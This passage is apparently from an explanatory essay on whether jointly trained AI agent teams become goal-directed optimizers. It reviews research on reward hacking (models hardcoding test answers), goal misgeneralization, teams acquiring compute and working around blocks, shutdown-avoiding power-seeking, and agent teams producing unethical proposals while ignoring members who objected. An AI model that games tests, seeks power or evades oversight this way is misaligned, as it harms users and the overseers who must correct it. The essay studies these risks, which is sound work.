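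In training, this team satisfied the optimality claim with ε = 0, and an observer who assumed it was trying to maximize profit would have predicted every order correctly. The training did optimize profit, since it found the numbers 20 and 50 among many worse ones, but the finished team has only those two numbers.

### Selection and control

The shop's team doesn't search, but a system can adapt without searching. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A *selection* process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. A *control* process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt. It senses, acts and senses again, and every action affects what it can do next. Joint training and workflow search are mostly selection. Once the shop's team is at work, it is like a controller,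 because it can't order 50 bags, see how the week goes and then go back and try a different order for the same week.

Demski thinks Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes too much. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing plans, and a plant copes with complicated surroundings with no apparent target represented inside it. A chess program is a controller that contains a search, since it compares many moves before making one. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like before they contain a search, but doesn't offer a precise definition.

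Suppose the stock agent had instead learned to send a request when the number of bags left equals daily sales times the last delivery time. After one late delivery, it would send its request at 40 bags instead of 20. It would still compare no options, but an observer could predict its behavior well, even under changed conditions, by assuming that it aims to keep the shelves full. That is not the goal the engineers scored. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to pursue an objective coherently.

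### What reward does to an agent

An agent that earns a lot of reward in training might care about the reward, the result that the reward measures, or neither. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents are unlikely to have reward itself as a goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the shop, a team that optimized reward would rather raise the profit figure in the training log without selling any coffee than sell coffee that the log doesn't count.

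His argument starts from what a training update does. Suppose the buyer agent gets a request, orders 50 bags, and profit is high. The update makes the buyer more likely to order 50 bags after future requests. The update doesn't require the buyer to represent profit, and in the policy-gradient formula the reward is only a number that multiplies the update. When training ends, the reward has no further effect on what the agents do.

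Turner accepts that training selects for agents that earn reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as ordering 50 bags. He also considers the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy for some learning algorithms, which in effect assume that the algorithm takes every possibility into account. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

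The essay covers policy-gradient methods that learn no model of the world, such as PPO. These include the GRPO-style training of language-model teams, but mostly not workflow search. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. PlaNet, an agent described in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), is a clear case. It learns to predict both the results of its actions and the reward that will follow, then compares many sequences of actions by their predicted reward. A buyer agent built this way would be designed to search for actions with high predicted profit.

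Language models have since been caught exploiting the way they are scored, for instance by writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner replies that such models find unintended ways of scoring well, which isn't the same as valuing the score for its own sake. But he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce reasoning about it.

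### Four things that training could produce

A team allows more possibilities than a single network, because a search can also take place between its members. Much of the last column is conjecture.

| Result of training | Example in the shop | Conditions that probably favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Habits without search | "Request at 20" and "order 50" | Few kinds of task, short tasks, a penalty on running time |
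| Search inside one member | The buyer agent estimates the profit from several possible orders and picks the best | Varied tasks, a capable model that has most of the information, memory |
| Search spread over messages and files | The buyer agent lists suppliers, the stock agent estimates sales under each, and a shared file records the best plan so far | Long and varied tasks, information divided among members, free communication |
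| A goal that matches the metric only in training | Either kind of search, aimed at full shelves | Something easy to recognize that always accompanied a good score |

The boundary between habits and search isn't sharp. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* describes a spectrum from systems that work out a good answer when they need one to systems that apply a fixed function learned earlier, with people somewhere in between.

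Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of why variety should favour search. Training has a total amount P of optimization to spend. It can use some of it to build a search of strength x, at a cost of f(x), and divide the rest among N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own rules. The amount that benefits each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x.

The system can use its full search strength in every situation it meets, whereas tuning is divided among the N kinds of situation. Suppose the budget P is 10,000 and a search of strength x uses f(x) = x² of it. With two kinds of situation, the best strength is 1, which adds almost nothing to the roughly 5,000 units of tuning each kind receives. With 200 kinds, the best strength is 100, which uses the whole budget and gives each kind 100 units, compared with 50 from tuning alone. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and nobody knows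 what f looks like for a real network.

They also expect memory to make search more likely, since a system that stores partial results has more time to finish a long calculation. When they wrote, a network that kept its memory between episodes was hypothetical, but language-model agents can now get much the same effect by writing notes to a file. A penalty on running time should make search less likely, because it favours rules worked out in advance. Penalising a team for every word it writes may therefore make it rely more on such rules and less on search.

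A search spread over several members seems harder for training to find. The stock agent's estimates don't help until the buyer agent uses them, and the buyer agent gains nothing by asking for them until they are good, much as neither player in the climbing game gains by moving first. Language models reduce this obstacle because they can already propose and compare plans in writing before joint training starts. If the members hold different information, as in the two-bit game, it may also be impossible for any one member to do the whole search. Both considerations are plausible, but they rest on argument rather than measurement.

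Evidence that training can produce search comes mainly from single networks. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Guez and colleagues in which networks showed signs of goal-directed planning and could solve harder problems than the ones they trained on. They also cite von Oswald and colleagues, who analyzed transformers (the type of network behind language models) in 2023 and found a simple optimization algorithm inside. Ngo and colleagues still consider it an open question how far networks plan towards goals when they have no built-in planner.

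### Goals that fit only the training conditions

There is better evidence that trained agents can competently pursue the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, and distinguish it from *capability misgeneralization*, in which an agent becomes incompetent in unfamiliar conditions. The shop's two fixed rules are an example of capability misgeneralization. With slow deliveries at $11 a bag, a team following these rules loses about $14 a day. A team that aims for full shelves would learn about the delay, send its requests earlier and lose $20 a day, because it would sell more coffee at a loss. Ngo and colleagues likewise say that better predictions can do harm if a planning agent has the wrong goal.

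The standard examples come from simple games. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment with the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In another game, agents used keys to open chests, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters switched to levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected every key, although they could use only half of them.

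The keys matter for power-seeking because they are a resource. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training on many real-world tasks could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself, since so many tasks require them. The coding team could therefore come to collect computing time even when more of it wouldn't raise its score. The team could seek power in this way without being anywhere near optimal.

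Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such goals more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a small maze, some with one target and others with a second target in a later stage of training. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The agents' preferences were consistent well outside their training, which had never required them to choose between objects. By giving every object a score, Brown and Young could correctly predict an agent's preference in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

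Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, and when the two targets shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could change the result considerably. Knowing a team's most recent metric may therefore not be enough to predict its goal. However, the experiment used single agents in toy mazes and measured their choices rather than whether they searched.

Reward alone can't distinguish between policies that score equally well in training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified case in which training changes only how often a model uses each of several fixed policies. They prove that policies with lower rewards die out. Among those tied for the highest reward, whichever was most common at the start keeps increasing its lead. In the shop, the two fixed rules and a real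 pursuit of profit all earn $30 a day until the supplier changes. Under this analysis, the outcome would depend on which of these the agents were most inclined towards before training.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built an extreme example. They taught a small language model to answer half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A but fell from 40 percent to zero on B. The researchers deliberately taught the model both policies, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how often ordinary training produces one.

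### Would more varied training produce a real profit seeker?

The engineers could train the shop's team with thousands of suppliers whose prices and delivery times all differ. A list with a separate rule for each supplier would then be impractically long, so the team would have to learn something more general. This is the best reason to expect strong training on varied tasks to turn a team into an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues accept this reasoning, so they suggest that restricting systems to narrow tasks, as in Drexler's collection of services, might make inner optimizers less likely.

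But general rules don't have to involve search. The formula for the best order size works for any delivery fee and storage cost, and multiplying daily sales by the delivery time shows when to request more. If the team also learned to stop ordering when a bag costs more than it can earn, it would look like a profit maximizer across nearly all of those suppliers without comparing any plans. It would still fail if a supplier began sending stale beans, because none of its formulas covers quality. Varied tasks favour general search only when no short set of rules can handle their differences. Hubinger and colleagues contrast tic-tac-toe, which simple rules solve perfectly, with chess, for which the best programs they knew of used search.

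A team that does learn to search may still search for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues point out that substitutes for the real objective are often easier to compute. A child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts, without having to work out how an injury might affect its number of descendants twenty years later. Aiming for full shelves is likewise easier than tracing the effect of every order on profit. Training with varied prices would penalize aiming for full shelves, but not a substitute that still correlated with profit at every price the engineers tried.

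### Training that continues while the team works

The shop's team failed partly because its training had stopped. If the engineers keep updating the agents on each week's profit, the stock agent's threshold will start to rise after the new supplier takes over. The team's behavior can then keep adapting to profit without either agent having a goal. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems like this, in which a slow but reliable outer process, such as bankruptcy, corrects a faster inner one that may be misguided.

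In Demski's terms, the team and its training process now form a controller, which measures profit, adjusts and measures it again. This weakens Drexler's distinction between a drift and a will. If the engineers block the coding team's usual way of getting more computing time while training continues, the updates will reinforce any other way the agents happen to find, as long as extra computing still raises the score. From outside, this would look like a goal-directed team finding a way around an obstacle. The engineers could stop this behavior by ending the updates or changing the score, but that might not work on a team whose agents had learned to want computing time.

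Continued training is also slow. If each weekly update raises the stock agent's threshold by 2 bags, going from 20 to 40 takes ten weeks, and if the delivery time changes every month, the team may never catch up. A buyer agent that reasoned about profit could read the new supplier's terms and adjust the same day. Updates also come only after a mistake, which is too late if the mistake bankrupts the shop.

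The effects of repeated updates may not carry over to new conditions either. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled tasks with years and gave a model policies that could resist retraining. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks but left it weak on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks still did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. The example is as artificial as the one with Alice and Bob, but it shows how a team could do well on the tasks in every round of retraining and still fail on the tasks that follow.

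### Dangerous plans without an agent that wants anything

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, argues that looking for a system with bad goals misses part of the danger. In the essay's story, a language model has no memory or desires and only produces helpful text. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It replies with a short program that prompts the same model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

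Veedrac then imagines what might happen if the user ran the program. Some copies of the model detect that they are badly coordinated, so they add a record of the time left and a shared database. Eventually one branch of the program shuts down the others. The model's weights never change, and all the optimization happens in its prompts and outputs.

Everything after the first program is speculation. But agent teams have some of this structure from the start, since their members prompt each other, can share files and may run code they have written. In the story's actual ending, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, whereas a coding team that runs its own code automatically has nobody to make that decision.

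A commenter on the essay objected that agency and optimization power can't be independent under any reasonable definitions. Veedrac partly agrees, because the essay describes the first program as an agent, with a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. The story is therefore better evidence for search spread over messages and files than for optimization without any goal-directed system. If something like the story can happen, a team's dangerous goal might exist only in the text that its members pass to each other.

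## How can one test whether a team behaves as one goal-directed agent?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a collective agent whose abilities and goals differ from those of every member. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) takes up this warning. A test for such an agent has to treat the team as a whole, because the team's goal might exist only in the messages its members pass to each other, and an engineer wouldn't find it by examining the members one at a time.

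A record of the team's behaviour isn't enough to show that it acts as one goal-directed agent, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, under a constant function that values every outcome at 5, all actions are equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing a system this way makes no false predictions, but also no informative ones. A useful hypothesis specifies a goal outside the team's own actions, such as passed tests, and predicts what the team will do after somebody changes its situation. The coffee shop's two fixed rules, for example, looked just like a pursuit of profit until the supplier changed.

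### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit does fit the definition, since it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

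Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3.

Experimenters can now move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, or change the ice, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Either change alone makes left the better choice. A mouse that simply likes walking right will fail both tests. A mouse that always heads towards the smell of cheese will pass when the cheese moves but fail when the ice changes. If the mouse switches to going left both times, it is choosing according to where it will end up, which is much better evidence that it is trying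 to get the cheese.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, for example over repeated trials. If the coffee shop's agents cannot find out that deliveries now take four days, we can't infer anything about their goals from their failure to adapt.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where the experimenter draws its boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat trained systems the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its weights are fixed. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process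 that creates them.

By this standard, the coffee shop's two fixed rules aren't an agent, but the rules together with weekly retraining could be. The distinction is less clear for language models, because a team with fixed weights can still read a notice about the new supplier and order earlier. An experimenter should therefore specify whether the test covers the team with fixed weights alone, that team with its notes, or the team while it is still being trained.

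### A score for goal-directedness

Behaviour can also fit a goal to a greater or lesser degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, for how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal. The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose the decisions to predict and a utility function U over their results.
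2. For each level of success that the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This avoids any assumption about the system beyond its goal and its competence.
3. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing every option with equal probability.

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 give each option d a probability proportional to e^(βU(d)). The number β measures competence: at β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the system nearly always picks the best option. For a Markov decision process, the score is

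MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π_β(D | s) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions D, π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the predicting policy, s is the state in which the system makes the decision, and n_D is the number of options. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose a team repeatedly chooses among four options, one worth 1 and the other three worth 0. It takes the best option 80 percent of the time and each of the others 6.7 percent of the time. The goal-based policy with β = 2.5 gives exactly these probabilities, so its average log-likelihood is

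0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.067 = −0.72.

Choosing at random among four options gives ln 0.25 = −1.39, so the team scores 0.67 nats out of a possible 1.39. With only two options, 80 percent success would score 0.19 out of 0.69, because random choice would already succeed half the time.

The pattern of mistakes matters too. If the four options were worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, a team pursuing that goal should choose the option worth 0 less often than the one worth 2. A team that spreads its mistakes evenly would score only 0.56.

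A high score is harder to reach on an easy task. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff, and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell, since more policies did well by accident. When the program could pick whichever utility function best predicted the policies' behavior, the score stayed high. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so they appeared to have a narrower goal than the real one.

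The score can mislead if the experimenters choose the wrong variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on its own text would be pointless. If the experimenters leave out the variable that a team actually pursues, the score may be too low.

MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations the experimenter samples. Suppose a different option becomes the best of the four, but the team keeps taking the old one 80 percent of the time. Predictions made with the original β now have an average log-probability of −2.54 nats, which is 1.16 nats worse than chance. But if an analyst fits β again, the team's MEG is +0.12, because β can be negative, so reliably avoiding a goal also raises the score. To test whether a goal survives a change, an analyst should fix the goal and β beforehand.

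A theorem in the paper is useful for testing teams that work over long periods. If a system's decisions can affect a distant result only through some nearer state, the system scores at least as high for goals defined on the nearer state as for goals defined on the distant result. Suppose the coding team's work today affects next month's pass rate only through the files, access rights and computing time that remain tonight. An engineer who suspects the team of planning for next month can then look for evidence in those. A high score for goals about computing time, for example, wouldn't show whether the team values the time itself or what it can later do with it.

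### When several agents count as one

Jørgensen and colleagues study groups, which neither of these papers covers. They compare two causal models of the same system. The detailed model includes every member, and the simpler one replaces the group with a single agent that has one utility function. The simpler model is valid if it predicts the same results as the detailed one for every change it covers. To exclude constant utility functions, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations.

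Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor picks the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately, so neither directly tries to obtain reward. Suppose going left earns a reward with probability 0.2 and going right with probability 0.7. An accurate critic rates the two actions 0.2 and 0.7, and the actor goes right. If an experimenter swaps the probabilities, the critic's ratings swap too, and the actor goes left. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single reward-maximizing agent is a valid short model of this pair.

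A group can therefore pursue a goal that none of its members pursues, at least under the strong condition that each member responds perfectly to every change. The actor can't respond to new probabilities until the critic has learned them, so the result applies to the pair while it is still learning, not to a frozen copy.

Two agents with the same utility function may or may not form a single agent, depending on how they reason about each other. In another of their examples, two agents earn 1 together if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each agent only picks the best reply to what the other currently does, both can keep choosing 0, as the players in the climbing game stay at 7. A single agent controlling both choices would always earn 2, so the single-agent model is wrong here. The model becomes valid if each agent has accurate beliefs about its partner and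 chooses as though the partner will adapt to its choice.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member keeps the same policy whatever happens to the rest of the system. The proof requires that the short model preserve every difference in what the group observes, and that every change in the short model correspond to a possible change in the detailed one. The coffee shop's frozen rules are a good candidate for this theorem, since neither would change under any supplier.

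They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. The simulation changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax might, and a program tried to predict each country's new level by treating the country as a single agent. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original level:

| How citizens' preferences set the country's level | Change in prediction error |
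|---|---|
| A scheme with payments that make honest reporting worthwhile | 95% lower |
| Taking the median vote | 89% lower |
| Letting one randomly chosen citizen decide | 9% higher |

The same citizens resembled a single agent under two of the rules but not under the third. This supports looking at how a team combines its members' decisions as well as at the members themselves. But a baseline that never responds to change is easy to beat, and a model that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, would have been a stronger comparison. The simulated citizens were also perfectly rational by design, and the paper has no experiment with language models.

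### Information that no member has alone

Unlike the causal tests, the measure of *synergy* in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) doesn't need a hypothesis about the team's goal. It tests whether the members together carry information about the group's future that no member carries alone.

The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose two agents each write down a random bit, and the group's result is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Neither bit alone gives any information about the result, but together they determine it, so they provide 1 bit of synergy.

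Riedl's main test compares how well the group predicts its own future with how well the separate members predict it:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ measures the whole group at time t, and Xₖₜ is what member k does at that time. If the two agents' result stays the same in the next round, then S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If ten agents instead all write down the same random bit, and that bit is also the group's result now and in the next round, then each agent's bit perfectly predicts the next result, so S = 1 − 10 = −9. A positive S is evidence of synergy, but a negative S may only mean that the members agree. Riedl therefore added a test for synergy in pairs of agents, which needs no measurement of the whole group.

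In Riedl's experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent responds to "too high" by lowering its number a lot, the total falls below the target, so the group does better when some agents adjust and others hold still. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second added a personality and background for each agent, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do.

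On the main test, only about 3.5 percent of groups had a result significant at the 5 percent level, which is fewer than expected by chance. When the groups were pooled, the evidence for synergy was extremely strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶). A bias-corrected estimate was also above zero under all three prompts, though least clearly for the agents that had to think about each other (p = 0.02). The test may therefore detect a tendency across hundreds of teams, but I wouldn't use it to diagnose a single team.

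The prompts did change how the groups coordinated. The current guesses of any three agents helped predict the group's next error when the agents were told to think about the others, but not under the other two prompts. The best pair among the three already provided most of this information, which suggests that each agent was aligning with the common feedback rather than working out a complicated three-way arrangement. Agents with personalities also settled into more distinct roles, especially when told to think about the others.

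None of this made a significant difference to how often the groups found the target. Neither synergy nor *redundancy*, the information that several agents share, predicted success alone, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). All these results come from one game, in which Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave similar evidence of synergy, while the much smaller Llama 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting.

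Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a group's behaviour emergent only if its members carry synergistic information about the results that matter for the task. Their evidence about teams of AI agents comes mainly from the same guessing game, so it isn't independent confirmation. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to define redundancy, and that a full breakdown of who carries which information becomes impractical with six or more sources.

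Synergy is evidence of coordination, but a team can coordinate without pursuing a goal. Riedl notes that synergy also arises in very simple systems, including models of contagion. Riedl and Rosas explain that synergy is fragile because losing one member can destroy it, whereas redundancy makes a group robust. In the example with two random bits, removing either agent removes all information about the result. A team that keeps pursuing its goal after losing a member needs some redundancy, so the team with the highest synergy could be the worst at coping when a member is replaced.

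### A test protocol

To test whether joint training turned the coding team into one goal-directed agent, an engineer can combine these methods. Before changing anything, the engineer writes down what a team trying to get tests to pass would do and what a team repeating its habits would do. A model fitted to the team's logs can supply the second prediction. The engineer then freezes the weights, makes each change, gives the team a way to discover it, and records which prediction is closer.

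| What changes | Example | If the team pursues passed tests | If the team has only habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The usual way to get computing time no longer works, and the tests need more of it | It looks for another way or writes a faster program | It repeats the failed request |
| Member | A replacement tester never reports faults | The coder or planner starts checking the program | The coder waits for reports that don't come |
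| Channel | The tester's messages no longer reach the coder | The tester leaves its reports in a shared file | The tester keeps sending messages |
| Metric | The engineers announce that only short programs will score | It keeps aiming for passed tests, or aims for short programs if it pursues whatever scores | It writes the same kind of program as before |

No single row is conclusive, because a team with many habits might happen to have one that fits the new situation. The engineer therefore needs to try several changes of each kind, including some unlike anything in training.

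The environment test also needs a version in which extra computing time is useless. If half a minute is enough to pass every test and the team still gathers hours of computing time, the engineer can block its usual way of getting it and see whether the team finds another. If it does, that suggests the team had come to pursue computing time for its own sake. If it stops, gathering computing time was probably only a habit.

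When the engineer replaces a member, how the other members respond matters more than the team's score. A lower score isn't enough to show that the team had no goal, because the team may only have lost its private conventions, as the Hanabi players did. Replacing each member in turn also helps. If the team stops adapting only when the planner is replaced, the planner is probably an agent with two assistants.

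Cutting a channel can lower any team's score, no matter how goal-directed the team is. In the game with two private bits, the best possible win rate falls from 100 to 75 percent when the agents can't send a message. The engineer should therefore compare the team's score with the best score any team could get without that channel. If the team can still handle routine tasks after the cut but not new ones, the agents were probably using the messages to search for solutions.

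The change of metric is the hardest to interpret, because language models follow instructions. A team that switches to short programs may be pursuing whatever the engineers score, or it may be doing as it was told. To tell these apart, the engineers can give an instruction that conflicts with the score and see which one the team follows.

Every test needs a control team with the same models, roles, prompts and tools, but whose agents were not trained together. If the trained team finds a new source of computing time in 60 percent of runs and the control team does so in 55 percent, most of that ability came from the language models themselves. A second control team, with each agent trained separately on its own job, would show how much of the difference comes from practice alone. Detecting a difference between 60 and 40 percent with 80 percent probability takes about 95 runs of each team.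 Those runs should include teams from several separate training runs, because a single team could have picked up an unusual habit by chance.

### Teams that nobody trained together

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, illustrates why the untrained comparison matters. The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. They used prompts to assign the teams roles and a common goal, but did not train the members together.

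In ten of the tasks, a consultancy wrote business proposals, such as how to increase a bank's loan profits, for situations in which American regulators had acted against real companies. In the other two, a software team built a news recommendation system and a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour in both software tasks, because more misinformation brought more views in the news task and treating fewer patients saved money in the hospital task.

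With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. The proposals were scored for ethics on how well they followed principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for the model. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores on the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

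When agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Shen and colleagues think the transcripts suggest that the team's behavior came partly from how managers divided the work, although from outside the team could look like a single agent that pursues profit and works around anyone who objects. Managers assigned narrow jobs, and an agent that only had to project revenue didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents also failed to correct each other. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and a colleague that had written a more balanced algorithm approved it without objecting.

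This explanation is based on reading transcripts, and the researchers didn't test whether the teams had developed a goal of their own. Because they gave every team a common business goal, the study can't rule out that a shared goal contributed. It does show that even without joint training, a team can behave worse than its members would alone. An engineer who found the same pattern in a jointly trained team, and compared that team only with single agents, could easily attribute to the training an effect of dividing the work.

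The effect also varied a lot between models. With the newer Opus 4.5, the teams' disadvantage in ethics shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy task and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the hospital task, on the same 0-to-1 scale, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. The untrained comparison team must therefore use the same models as the trained one, since results from an older version may not carry over.

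## Do the power-seeking theorems apply to a team's joint policy?

An engineer can run such tests only on a team that already exists. A theorem about optimal policies could let the engineer spot a risk earlier, because applying it requires only a description of the environment and the possible rewards. Premise 3 of the power-seeking argument, that optimal policies tend to seek power, rests on such theorems. They concern a single agent, so they apply to a team's joint policy only if it meets their conditions.

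### What the original theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study one agent in a finite Markov decision process, which the agent can see completely. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal agent collects from s onwards under the reward function R, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change what it earns there. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions.

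Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there will pick the best, so its power is the average of the highest of three draws, 3/4.

However, the result depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains only a function that rewards an agent for being switched off, the switched-off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its *permutations*, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. They say that most reward functions favour action a over action b if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour a as favour b.

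*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, and staying alive is optimal in the other four.

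The theorem also requires a symmetry in the environment. Every policy has a *visit distribution*, which records how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. The visit distributions available after action a must include a copy of those available after action b, made by swapping some pairs of states. The two actions must also lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way. Under these conditions, most reward functions favour a, whatever the value of γ.

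Such exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues add a version for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run (the case γ = 1). Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so only the states and cycles where the agent can end up have to match. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that stays on can usually reach several others, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

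Even so, the more powerful state isn't always the better choice. In one of their examples, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3. But going north-east is optimal twice as often, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

### Two levers

Suppose agents A and B each have a lever. If both pull, the team can then choose outcome X, Y or Z. Otherwise, the outcome is W. Both agents see everything and share one reward, so a single agent that chooses joint actions could replace them, and the theorem applies to their joint policy.

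If the four outcomes have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome lies behind the levers three times in four. The position behind the levers has power 3/4 and W has power 1/2, so pulling both levers is a power-seeking joint action. Neither agent can take that action alone. If B never pulls, the team gets W whatever A does, so an engineer who tested A with such a partner would find that A's pull gained nothing.

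The power-seeking argument is therefore right that a team can seek power that no member could obtain alone. But suppose the engineers use one fixed metric that scores W as 1 and every other outcome as 0. The best joint policy then always leaves at least one lever alone, so the chance that an optimal team keeps the other three outcomes open is zero. The theorem doesn't predict what this team will do, but it remains true, since three of the four permutations of the metric give the 1 to one of those three outcomes.

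### When the members see different things

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the state, but team members with separate observations don't. Suppose one of X, Y and Z, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1, the other two give 0, and W gives 0.5. After both agents have pulled their levers, only A learns which outcome gives 1, and B must choose without A's help. A single agent with A's information would pull both levers and get 1 instead of 0.5. The team would get only 1/3 on average by pulling them, so its best joint policy is to take W.

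This reverses if A can send B one yes-or-no message to tell it whether X is the rewarded outcome. B then takes X after a yes and guesses between Y and Z after a no, so the team wins two times in three, which is better than 0.5.

The result also depends on when A learns the answer. If A can't send a message but learns the answer before anyone pulls, A can choose to pull only when X is the rewarded outcome, while B always pulls and always takes X. The team then averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 2/3 and opens the levers in a third of the games, whereas a single informed agent would open them every time.

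Coding agents that read each other's files are therefore closer to the theorem's conditions than agents that keep separate notes. Better communication usually makes a team more capable, but it can also make it worthwhile for the team to keep its options open when it wasn't before.

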